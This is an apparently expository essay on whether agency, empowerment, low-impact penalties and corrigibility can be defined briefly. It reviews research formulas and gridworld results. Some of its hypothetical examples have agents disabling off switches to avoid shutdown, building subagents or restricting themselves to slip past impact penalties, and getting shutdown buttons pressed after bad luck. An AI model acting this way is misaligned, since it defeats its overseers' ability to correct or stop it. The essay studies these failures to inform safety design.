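### What the formulas leave blank

Each formula is short partly because it leaves something for the user to fill in. For universal intelligence, the user must choose the reference machine that defines K. On a machine whose one-bit program produces an environment made for thermostats, a thermostat would score at least 0.5 out of a possible 1, though Legg and Hutter expect the choice to matter little among reasonable machines. The user must also approximate K, which is uncomputable.

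Orseau and colleagues have to choose which class of goals an agent can have. In one test, a triangle headed for a magenta balloon, then turned round and went to a green one. If agents had to keep one goal throughout, the device explanation was favoured by about a trillion to one. If they could occasionally switch goals, the agent explanation was favoured by about 700 trillion to one. Allowing switches is sensible, since people change their minds, but the classification depended on that choice as well as on the triangle's behaviour.

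The language for describing devices is also a problem. If it is a general programming language, it can express a planner, so describing an agent as a device lengthens the description by at most the length of the planner. This limits how strong the evidence for agency can get. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for slow computation, but the planning in agent explanations would not be penalised, so everything might then look like an agent. To offset this, they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of goals, a factor chosen by hand.

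Kenton and colleagues' test depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the cheese, the test may identify the mouse's position as its goal. A more worrying failure occurs in assistance games, where the person and the robot share one reward function, so the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It therefore can't make the distinction that designers most need if they want to protect the person's agency from the robot.

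MEG depends on which variables and goals are chosen. If a broken thermostat keeps the heater on all the time and the room is too cold half the time, the thermostat scores zero for keeping the room near the setting but 0.69 for keeping the heater on. Any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score if its own actions can count as its goal. MEG also gives 0.69 to a mouse that always runs away from cheese, although MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign would distinguish it from one that seeks cheese.

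Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Its behaviour in one maze may fit all three. They conclude that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness, only a measure of how well a formal model fits a system. More experiments, such as offering the mouse other food, could rule out some of these goals, but no finite set can settle every finer distinction between possible goals.

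### Is agency complicated, or just relative?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a general version of this argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. On their account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Applying each condition requires a choice. For example, the boundary of a person using a stick could include the stick or leave it out. One could also say that a rock has the goal of "convincing all observers that it is a rock", so we need some principle for ruling out meaningless goals. They call these choices a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

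A frame-dependent definition can still be short. Speed is relative, but its definition is "distance divided by time", and for a train you only need to add "relative to the track". A definition of agency could consist of a short formula and a description of the frame. If that description uses 20 of a system's 100,000 concepts, it adds about 340 bits. The description would be much longer for a system without a concept of a person. So agency may well have a short description conditional on a system's concepts, but we can infer little from the one-line formulas about the length of its description from scratch.

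The comparison with speed is too optimistic in one way. A simple rule converts speeds from one frame to another, but no such rule is known for agency. This matters for robustness because a system that can choose the frame can choose one in which respecting people's agency does not constrain it. Designers therefore have to fix the frame in advance, including for unfamiliar cases. For example, if someone lets an AI assistant make most of their decisions, designers have to settle whether the assistant is part of the person, like the stick, or part of their environment. A system told to preserve that person's agency would act very differently depending on the answer.

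### Counting what someone could do

Empowerment avoids some of these questions by measuring how much a person can influence the future, without asking what they are aiming for. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. For a person in situation s, it is

𝔈(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the person's action, S′ is the situation that follows, and I is mutual information. The maximum is over all the ways they could choose their actions. Engineers call this quantity channel capacity: it is how many bits the person could send to the future through their actions. As *Empowerment* (2013) explains, only potential influence matters, so an unlocked door counts even if nobody uses it.

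For example, a light switch that always works gives someone 1 bit of empowerment. If it does the opposite of what they intended 10% of the time, they have 0.53 bits. If the light comes on at random, they have none, even though both outcomes are possible.

When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states a person can reach (*Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, 2018). Suppose someone on a 5 × 5 grid has two moves, and on each move they can stay still or step up, down, left or right.

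| Position | Cells within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Corner, with a box on one neighbouring cell | 4 | 2 bits |
| Corner, with boxes on both neighbouring cells | 1 | 0 bits |

An assistant that maximises this number will free a trapped person without knowing where they want to go. Empowerment is attractive as a target mainly because the assistant doesn't have to infer people's wants from their behaviour, which is difficult.

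Du and colleagues (2020) and Myers and colleagues (2024) used approximations of empowerment to train assistants that help simulated people without modelling their goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing and programming. The assistant learns to write only the predictable parts, leaving the important decisions to the human. To make the training data, the method uses a language model to estimate how likely each continuation is, then keeps the longest one whose combined probability stays above a threshold. For instance, if the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the first three have a combined probability of 0.68 and all four have 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant would learn to write the first three and stop.

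This division of work is sensible, but it relies on a language model trained on huge amounts of human text, so the objective is short only for a designer who already has such a model.

### Empowering one person at another's expense

The formula covers one person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to a bystander. They placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant on 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal, which then reappeared somewhere else. One kind of assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and the other learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. Yang and colleagues counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

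They used 100 random layouts for each set of abilities:

| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered by maximising user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered by inferring user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the assistant never let them out, because the user's goal never appeared there. The goal-inferring assistant often froze the bystander, perhaps because it treated their movements as noise that got in the user's way. The empowerment maximiser had less reason to freeze the bystander, since its calculations already assumed they would move at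 random.

The 27% figure may make empowerment look safer than it is, because the trained assistant is compared with one that acts at random, and a random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so. The experiments also use tiny worlds with simulated people. But the basic problem doesn't depend on these details, because an objective that leaves someone out gives the assistant no reason to protect them.

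The obvious fix is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where maximising the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The combined objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

Adding also requires deciding how to weigh people against each other. Suppose the user is in one corner of the grid with a box on one neighbouring cell, and the bystander is in the opposite corner with no boxes nearby. Moving the box next to the bystander gives the user 2.58 bits and leaves the bystander with 2. The total stays at 4.58, so the assistant has no reason to prefer moving the box or leaving it. The logarithm gives some protection against trapping people. To make up for reducing the bystander from four reachable cells to one, the assistant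 would have to quadruple the number of cells the user can reach. That is impossible on this grid, but an assistant could easily do it in a larger world.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a fair way to combine power across people and over time. It also criticises empowerment for ignoring people's limited rationality and whether they can achieve their goals. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) replaces channel capacity with a measure of someone's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. Both avoid listing what people actually want, but they need a rule for combining people's power, which the original channel-capacity formula didn't include.

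### What the short formula omits

Empowerment treats all distinguishable states as equally worth reaching. A keypad that displays any six-digit number gives its owner about 20 bits of empowerment, compared with 3.7 for someone who can walk freely from the centre of the grid. An assistant could therefore score well by giving people keypads. Designers could exclude the display from the states that count, but they would then have to specify which differences matter to people, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

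The original definition also counts only effects the person can observe, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes, so someone in a convincing simulation where they could do anything would have enormous empowerment. Measuring effects on the real world instead would exclude effects inside the simulation, but designers would then have to specify the right variables in the system's model, which is the pointers problem again.

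More options aren't always better, either. Dan, who plans to diet but eats any cake within reach, might ask his assistant to lock the cake away. This would reduce his empowerment, at least in the short term, so an assistant that maximised empowerment only over the next few hours would refuse. A longer horizon might help if being healthy gave him more options later. Designers would also have to specify the right horizon.

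The most serious omission is manipulation. Channel capacity depends on what a person could do, so it stays the same if a system persuades them to always choose the option it promotes. Yang and colleagues use a variant called effective empowerment, which is based on how people actually choose. This measure would fall if manipulation made someone's choices more predictable, but it would also fall if they formed a habit they were happy with. Taken literally, it is zero for anyone whose next actions are certain, even if they have many other options. To distinguish such a habit from manipulation, designers would need to specify which influences on a person's choices are legitimate.

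## Can low impact be defined without listing what matters?

An assistant that protects people's options still needs to know which options and influences matter. A more modest target is an assistant that does its task and leaves the rest of the world mostly unchanged. The instruction "don't change much" looks brief and doesn't seem to require a list of what people care about, whereas "do good" may need a long description.

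Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from goals such as filtering spam or curing one person's cancer. A weak system would pursue these roughly as people intend. A very powerful one could stop the spam by shutting down the internet, or destroy the cancer by killing the patient and every cell in her body. Designers could add exceptions, such as "and don't kill anyone", but the list would have to grow with the system's abilities. Armstrong and Levinstein propose a single penalty for all kinds of impact instead:

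U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures how much the system changes the world, and μ sets how much weight R gets. u has an upper limit so that success at the task can't make up for an enormous R.

### Twenty billion questions

Every action changes something, and small changes can grow. Suppose a system makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election, and the choice of apricots over biscuits changes who wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count this as high impact, because the system couldn't have predicted it. So they compare probabilities instead of outcomes. Let X be the event that someone switches the system on, and let V be a long list of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Then

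R = max over v of | P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | not X) |

They think that restraining a superintelligent system would take millions or even billions of measurements. The list doesn't need to specify what matters because, in their view, a system couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of the measurements. If almost any varied list would do, the description could still be short, because a short program could pick a list at random from a catalogue of sensors.

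The weight μ is harder to choose. If designers start with a μ so high that the system does nothing and lower it gradually, a million steps might have no effect and the next might lead straight to dangerous behaviour. Picking one of a hundred settings takes only 7 bits, but there may be no safe setting. If people notice that the system has done anything, the news might affect economic policy or the future of AI, in which case every visible action has a high impact.

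### A baseline and a deviation

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact measure into two parts. The baseline s′ is the state to compare with, and the deviation d measures how far the actual state s is from it. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task and β is a weight like μ.

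One simple deviation is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But any irreversible action then earns the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing by breaking 99 more. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which measures how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

The sum covers all |S| possible states x. R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, for a world without chance, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can ever reach x from s and 0 if it can't.

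Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent some auxiliary reward functions, which may have nothing to do with its task. It then penalises any change in how well the agent could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward of type i that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then acted to maximize that reward. ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is again a weight.

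### The price of a vase

Imagine a room with two rows of three squares. The agent is in the top left corner, and its goal is to reach the top right corner. A vase on the square between the two corners breaks if the agent steps on it. The direct route takes two moves, and the detour along the bottom row takes four.

The agent can be on any of five squares while the vase is intact and any of six once the vase is broken, which makes 11 states. The agent can reach all 11 from the start, but after it steps on the vase it can reach only the six with a broken vase. Losing five of the 11 states gives a relative reachability penalty of 5/11, or about 0.45. The detour has no penalty. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and each move subtracts 0.1, the direct route is worth 0.8 − 0.45β and the detour is worth 0.6. The formula has no term for vases, but the agent still takes the detour if β is above 0.44.

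For AUP, suppose one auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase is intact, and another gives 1 for every step the agent spends in the top left corner. If each step's delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth 10. Doing nothing keeps both functions at 10. Stepping on the vase reduces the vase function to 1, the reward for the current step. It reduces the corner function to 9.1, because the agent misses one reward while it steps away and back. The penalty is (9 + 0.9)/20 = 0.495, before multiplying by λ. The first step of the detour affects only the corner function, so its penalty is 0.9/20 = 0.045.

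This example does list something that matters, since it includes a function about the vase, but random functions may work too. If a function gives each of the 11 states a random value, the state with the highest value has a broken vase with probability 6/11. With five such functions, the vase is broken in all five of the highest-valued states only about 5% of the time. Turner and colleagues found that five random functions were enough in a small gridworld where the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner.

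Oddly, relative reachability penalizes each broken vase half as much as the one before. If we ignore the agent's position, n vases can be broken or intact in 2ⁿ combinations. Breaking the first vase puts half of these out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. The second adds 0.25 and the tenth only 0.001, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is only about twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value and learning the weights from human feedback. That could fix the problem, but the weights would amount to a list of what matters.

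### Sushi on a conveyor belt

The obvious baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent took it off the belt to keep the world as it was, a behavior they call interference.

The next baseline was the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent had no reason to interfere. But this baseline failed when the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so every further step with an intact vase counted as a deviation. The agent therefore collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting.

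The stepwise baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, compares each action with doing nothing on that step only. The agent pays once for the rescue and has no reason to undo it. The results for relative reachability, in a version that also counts how long it takes to reach each state, were:

| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe | Avoids trapping a box in a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
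| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent never acts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent does nothing on this step | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that is about to be shut down unless it disables its off switch. Suppose its only auxiliary function gives 1 for each step it stays on, with a discount of 0.996 per step. Disabling the switch gains it 250 compared with being shut down. But under the one-step comparison the penalty is only 1, because if the agent did nothing now, it could still disable the switch on the next step. A "rollout" fixes this by comparing what would happen over many steps if the agent did nothing from then on.

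The off switch also shows why AUP penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that escapes shutdown keeps its abilities, so a penalty on losses alone gives it no reason to accept shutdown. However, penalising gains can also discourage improvements that people want.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline for measuring impact, because it can cause harm. If a system driving a car on a winding road stops steering, the car crashes. Compared with that outcome, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as an impact, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues say such a baseline is hard to define for every task.

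### Building an accomplice

AUP measures what the agent itself could do, so an agent can avoid the penalty by getting something else to act. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a robot that assembles a second robot. The first robot programs the second to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever the first would like, and it attaches the second robot's legs last. None of these steps changes how well the first robot could pursue the auxiliary goal, so it incurs no penalty. From then on it does nothing, which always carries no penalty under the stepwise baseline, while the second robot is free to act.

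With inaction rollouts, some restrictions remain, but they are weaker. They can stop the second robot from doing certain things without stopping it from gaining the power to do them. Relative reachability is more robust because it is meant to ensure that the agent keeps enough power, and building an independent robot doesn't help the agent get around that requirement.

Designers could count the second robot's powers as the first robot's own, but they would then have to define a subagent. The first robot could also set a boulder rolling, and it is unclear what it would mean to ask what the boulder could have done instead. In comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong calls defining a subagent a very tricky unsolved problem and suspects that it has no solution. The definitions of agency discussed earlier don't help much, because each depends on the user's choices.

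Even a perfect definition of a subagent wouldn't close the loophole, because an agent can reduce its measured power by restricting its own future actions. For example, it could jam its own steering so that it can't turn towards a forbidden button, then roll straight past the button without a penalty.

One reader concluded that a robust measure of impact would have to include details of the specific environment. The reader compared this to deciding whether parents are responsible for a vase their son broke, which depends on his age and many other facts. Turner replied that responsibility is a distraction and that simple measures had already worked in complex environments.

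### What the patches add

We can estimate the length of each patch at 17 bits a concept, for a system that already has the concepts:

| Patch | Problem | Added length |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the agent never acting | Interference | 2 concepts, 34 bits |
| Compare one step at a time | Offsetting | 1 concept, 17 bits |
| Average over later steps of inaction | Delayed effects | 3 concepts, 51 bits |
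| Penalise gains as well as losses | Escaping shutdown | 1 concept, 17 bits |
| Choose a safe default action | The winding road | Short for one task, unknown in general |
| Weight states by their value to people | The hundredth vase | About 27 bits per weighted concept |
| Count powers the agent has given away or blocked | Subagents and self-restriction | Unknown |

The patches that researchers have written as formulas add only about 120 bits, compared with the earlier estimate of 27,000 bits for human values as 1,000 weighted concepts. So the record doesn't show that low impact needs a long description. It gives more reason to doubt that the short descriptions are robust, since researchers found most of the failures by devising another gridworld. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that patching stops when people run out of reasons to think an idea is unsafe, which may happen before the idea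 is safe.

### SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The levels also contained fragile green patterns, which didn't affect the reward. The researchers measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

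SafeLife has billions of states, so learning to pursue random goals over all of them would take far too long. Instead, the agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. In the standard setup, the agent spent a million steps learning how to increase it, then 3.9 million steps learning the task while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The results below compare it with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty:

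| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns near a few green cells | 28% as much | Higher |
| Build patterns near more green cells | 63% as much | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% as much | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% as much | Similar |

A cruder method, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the tasks where nothing else was changing. But the agent usually earned no reward when yellow cells kept appearing.

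This was good evidence that a penalty can protect things its designers never mention. However, the agents were too weak to look for loopholes such as subagents, and the researchers tested them on their training levels. Turner and colleagues also couldn't explain why one auxiliary function worked well but larger sets worked poorly, even though more functions had helped in the earlier gridworlds. A final penalty weight (λ) of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values made it stop moving entirely.

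### Impact measures since SafeLife

In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) still described a formal definition of low impact as elusive. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes progress on choosing the weight, λ. It extends AUP to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, using conformal methods, which set thresholds based on observed errors. This gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, even with finite data.

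This approach still gets some information about values from feedback, because someone has to decide which outcomes are undesirable. A limit on the rate of bad outcomes is most useful for mistakes that people can recover from, because a 1% limit over 10,000 decisions allows 100 bad outcomes, and one of them could be a catastrophe.

Turner has become less enthusiastic about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. One reason, given on Turner's blog, TurnTrout, is that competition gives developers an incentive to skip safety measures that add costs. In a later note on the blog, Turner also rejects the assumption that a reward function specifies a system's goal. On this view, rewards only shape what happens inside the system during training, so adding a short penalty to the reward doesn't guarantee that the system will aim for low impact.

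### Can a measure be value-free, safe and useful?

In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be useful if it is independent of human values, and credited the point to Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. A fuller version of the objection is that no measure can be free of values, prevent every catastrophe and leave the agent useful. Forbidding all action meets the first two conditions, and imposing no penalty meets the first and third.

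Suppose some people cared about human superiority at board games more than almost anything else. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, would have been a catastrophe for them. A value-free measure of impact has to treat AlphaGo the same way whatever people care about, so it must either forbid AlphaGo for us or allow it for them. Someone could conceivably find any other useful action catastrophic too, so a measure that is safe for every conceivable set of values would not allow a system to do anything useful.

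This argument seems right, but designers only need a measure that works for actual people. Whatever else people want, nearly all of them need to stay alive and keep some control over their future. Turner's account of impact relies on this. In that account, impact happens to agents and not to the world itself. Jumbling stars that no one could ever reach would be a huge physical change, but it wouldn't matter to us. Some impacts matter only to agents with particular values. Others, such as a meteor hitting the Earth, matter to agents in general, and Turner calls these "objective impact."

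Turner also conjectures that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because gaining power helps to achieve them. If so, designers could avoid these catastrophes with an instruction like "Make paperclips, but don't gain power" (TurnTrout). This wouldn't protect the people who hate AlphaGo, so it wouldn't prevent every conceivable catastrophe. Turner estimated a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists, and a 65% chance that some version of AUP solves the problem of side effects for a very wide range of tasks when the system is less capable than people (TurnTrout).

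This account is about what people can attain, but the AUP formula measures what the AI system can attain. These often change together, as when a system breaks something useful, but a subagent can change one without the other. Measuring people's abilities directly would remove this mismatch, but designers would then need a pointer to people and their goals. If the measure also penalised gains in those abilities, the system would have a reason not to help anyone.

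### Effects that reach far away

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth suggests measuring impact by changes in natural abstractions, which summarize the information about a place that is relevant far away. Most of the world is far from any given place, so most goals depend mainly on these summaries, and averaging over many goals, as AUP does, should pick them out. This would explain why random goals can be useful, and it would define impact briefly without a list of what matters.

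But some things matter without having detectable effects far away in space or time. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that if no trace remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. By the same test, a machine that secretly killed that person might have had very little impact, if nobody today could tell. Designers could add "and count every person's life", which takes only a few concepts, but then they would have started listing what matters.

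Wentworth is more worried about usefulness. He expects AUP to more or less work as a way to tell a system not to mess up the rest of the world, but he doesn't think such a system could do much that is interesting. If people asked it for a material that took enormous amounts of energy to produce, it would make as little as possible. It would also have a reason to stop them from building a new industry with the material, because the industry would be a large effect of its work.

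Armstrong and Levinstein try to make exceptions for particular large effects. Suppose people need to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One system calculates the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one, and each acts as if the other is switched off. Each therefore predicts that the laser will miss, so it can give the correct coordinate without predicting a large impact. People then use both coordinates to aim the laser and deflect the asteroid. This works only if neither system can observe that the other is on, and people have to set up each exception in advance. The description therefore stays short only if people want a few large changes that they can already specify.

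## Is willingness to be corrected, or corrigibility, a simple idea?

A corrigible system accepts and assists its principal's efforts to correct, modify or shut it down. Impact measures are meant to limit the damage from a goal that designers got wrong, whereas corrigibility would let them fix the goal. If designers could reliably build a corrigible system, they could get everything else slightly wrong at first and improve it later.

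Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility probably has a core with a shorter description than human values as a whole. But he also thinks deferring to someone else is "anti-natural", meaning that it conflicts with how almost any capable mind works, so designers would struggle to find the core or to train it into a system with labelled examples. The two claims are compatible because something short, such as a cipher's key, can still be very hard to learn from examples.

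### The aliens test

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes a system that sees itself as its programmers see it, as unfinished and possibly flawed in ways it can't detect. So when a calculation strongly favours a drastic action, the system asks before acting. The entry suggests that a single principle might produce all of this. Roughly, the system should reason as if an outside force were building it, might have made mistakes, and could correct them only by observing the system and stepping in.

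This principle doesn't mention anything that people value. Aliens who wanted a corrigible AI, or an AI that wanted to build another AI, might arrive at the same principle. That would be good evidence that it has a short description. A principle that every kind of designer would derive from the problem alone can't contain facts about humans, so its description needn't be much longer than a statement of the problem plus a method of solving it. Human values would fail this test, because aliens would presumably value other things.

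However, it is a thought experiment, and manipulation seems to be the part of corrigibility most likely to fail it. Whether a remark informs or manipulates depends on the listener. One critic of Paul Christiano's work on corrigibility imagined a system that could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour of conversation. The system would never need to do anything on a list of forbidden behaviours, so the critic concluded that no such list could be complete. Christiano answered that, if asked, he would say he did not want his AI to change his values without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation.

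Christiano's answer keeps the description short because the system relies on the principal's own view of what counts as manipulation instead of a list. But corrigibility then includes a pointer to something the principal cares about. Aliens could use a pointer of the same form, though it would pick out different behaviour for them.

### Why deference might be anti-natural

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) collects explanations from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the early work on this problem. It gives two main reasons for pessimism. The first is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody changes it. A system whose goal is to make titanium cubes would predict fewer cubes if people gave it a different goal. The second is that solving hard problems requires finding ways around obstacles, and a programmer's safeguard is an obstacle.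 Designers would have to suppress the system's tendency to get around obstacles when people put them there on purpose, but preserve it in all other cases.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with a bizarre alien that eats babies. As he understands it, Christiano's argument is that a person who really wanted to be corrigible towards such an alien could manage it fairly easily, so training should be able to produce a system that is corrigible towards us. Yudkowsky replies that great respect for the alien, even instilled in childhood, wouldn't be enough, because as we became smarter and thought harder about what we cared about, our reasoning would lead us away from deferring to it.

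This example depends on our caring about babies. A system with no strong goals apart from deference would have less reason to stop deferring. Yudkowsky could answer that training rarely produces exactly the goals designers intend, so the system would probably have some other goal as well.

*Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024) uses "anti-natural" more narrowly, for properties that a ranking of final outcomes can't straightforwardly capture. Such a ranking can include "leave the forests standing" but not "don't resist when people change your ranking", because replacing a ranking usually leads to outcomes that are worse by that ranking. On this view, the system's ordinary goal can include caution, low impact and even a refusal to build dangerous successors. Only the lack of resistance, which takes one sentence to state, needs special treatment.

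One reader asked how anybody could tell, from the physical state of the universe in 100 years, whether someone was manipulated in 2032. The reply was that a preference for low-impact, reversible actions would discourage manipulation long enough for people to finish aligning the system. But this preference requires a robust definition of low impact, which nobody has yet.

### A shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a small version of the problem, in which the only correction is a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function, meaning a formula that scores outcomes, that would meet five requirements:

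1. The system shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent this.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds successors and subsystems only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An obvious approach is to give the system one utility function, U_N, for normal operation and another, U_S, for after someone presses a shutdown button, but the two have to be balanced. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth 2, and the chance of a press is 50%. The system expects 6, so it would give up 3 points to disable the button and be sure of 7. If shutdown were worth 20, the system would have a reason to alarm people into pressing the button.

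Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested making the system indifferent. He imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An AI that cares about the explosion has a reason to take control of the guard or the detonator, but an indifferent one doesn't. Soares and colleagues tried a version of this for the button:

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

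U = U_S + f(a), if somebody presses it

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

Here a is what the system does before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. The term f(a) subtracts the value the system expected from shutdown and adds the value it would have expected from carrying on. The expected score is then E[U_N | not pressed, a] whether or not the button is pressed, so the system gains nothing by changing the chance of a press. The definition takes three lines, given U_N and U_S.

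But the same equation means that, until it sees a press, the system behaves exactly as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery, and adding an emergency stop would lose it 0.01 points. Without the stop, the machines would keep running after a shutdown, and U_S would be a million points lower. But f(a) would be a million points higher to compensate, so the system leaves out the stop.

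The other failure is that the system can have a reason to get its button pressed after bad luck. Suppose U_N gives 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the system just watches the coin, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula gives 10 and the system builds the arm. A system that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would shut it down.

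Soares and colleagues thought they might be able to fix the coin problem by having the system consider what its actions cause rather than what they are evidence for. They thought the missing emergency stop would be harder to fix, because it results from the compensation that makes indifference work.

They also point out that U_S is hard to write. If someone presses the button when a system is halfway through constructing a building, U_S has to determine whether the system should stop every crane at once, make the site safe first, or take the building down. "Shut down safely" is only three words, but specifying it robustly may take many of the same concepts as specifying low impact.

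### Keeping the principal in charge

Harms (2024) argues in *0. CAST* that obedience, caution, transparency, low impact and willingness to shut down all come from one simple idea, roughly that of keeping the principal informed and in control. A good personal assistant does something like this by bringing decisions back to their employer and mentioning facts the employer may not know. Harms proposes training a system to have this as its only goal, because any other goal could give it a reason to resist correction. Harms calls this strategy Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST).

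Harms thinks people can learn to imitate corrigibility without much work. That is evidence that corrigibility has a short description for a human mind, but an AI system may lack the intuitions people build on. The target is simple partly because it leaves out ethics. A perfectly corrigible system would help a malicious principal, and Harms accepts that corrigible AI is extremely vulnerable to misuse.

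Corrigibility is surprisingly hard to turn into a formula. Turner adapted the definition of empowerment, proposing to measure corrigibility as the most information that a person's present policy can carry about the AI's later policy. But a system that sings when told to continue and dances when told to stop scores 1 bit, the same as one that obeys. The formula also needs a condition that the system changes in the way the person wants.

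Harms tried to do this by measuring the principal's power. In a simplified form, his formula is

power = E[ v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)) ]

where f(v′, v) is the outcome that the system brings about for a person whose real values are v′ but whose words express v. The formula draws v and v′ independently from a fixed distribution of possible values and scores both outcomes by v. Roughly, it measures how much better things go by the standard of v when the person's words express v than when they express the person's real values.

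This handles some kinds of manipulation. Suppose the system makes everyone order pizza because pizza is easiest to provide. People's words then no longer depend on their values, so the two terms are equal and each person's power is zero.

In November 2025, Harms said that the formula also rewards ruining the world. Suppose there are two equally likely sets of values. Each gives 1 to its own best outcome, 0 to the other set's best outcome and −1 to a ruined world. One system always obeys, while another obeys when a person's words don't match their values and ruins the world when they match.

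| The person's words | Obedient system | Ruinous system |
|---|---|---|
| Match their real values | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| Don't match | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.0 |

When what a person says matches what they value, the two terms describe the same outcome and cancel, so ruining the world doesn't lower the system's score. When it doesn't match, the second term describes what would have happened if the person had spoken sincerely. A system that ruins the world whenever people speak sincerely would have done so in that case, and subtracting that disaster raises its score. Since people usually say what they want, such a system would nearly always ruin the world.

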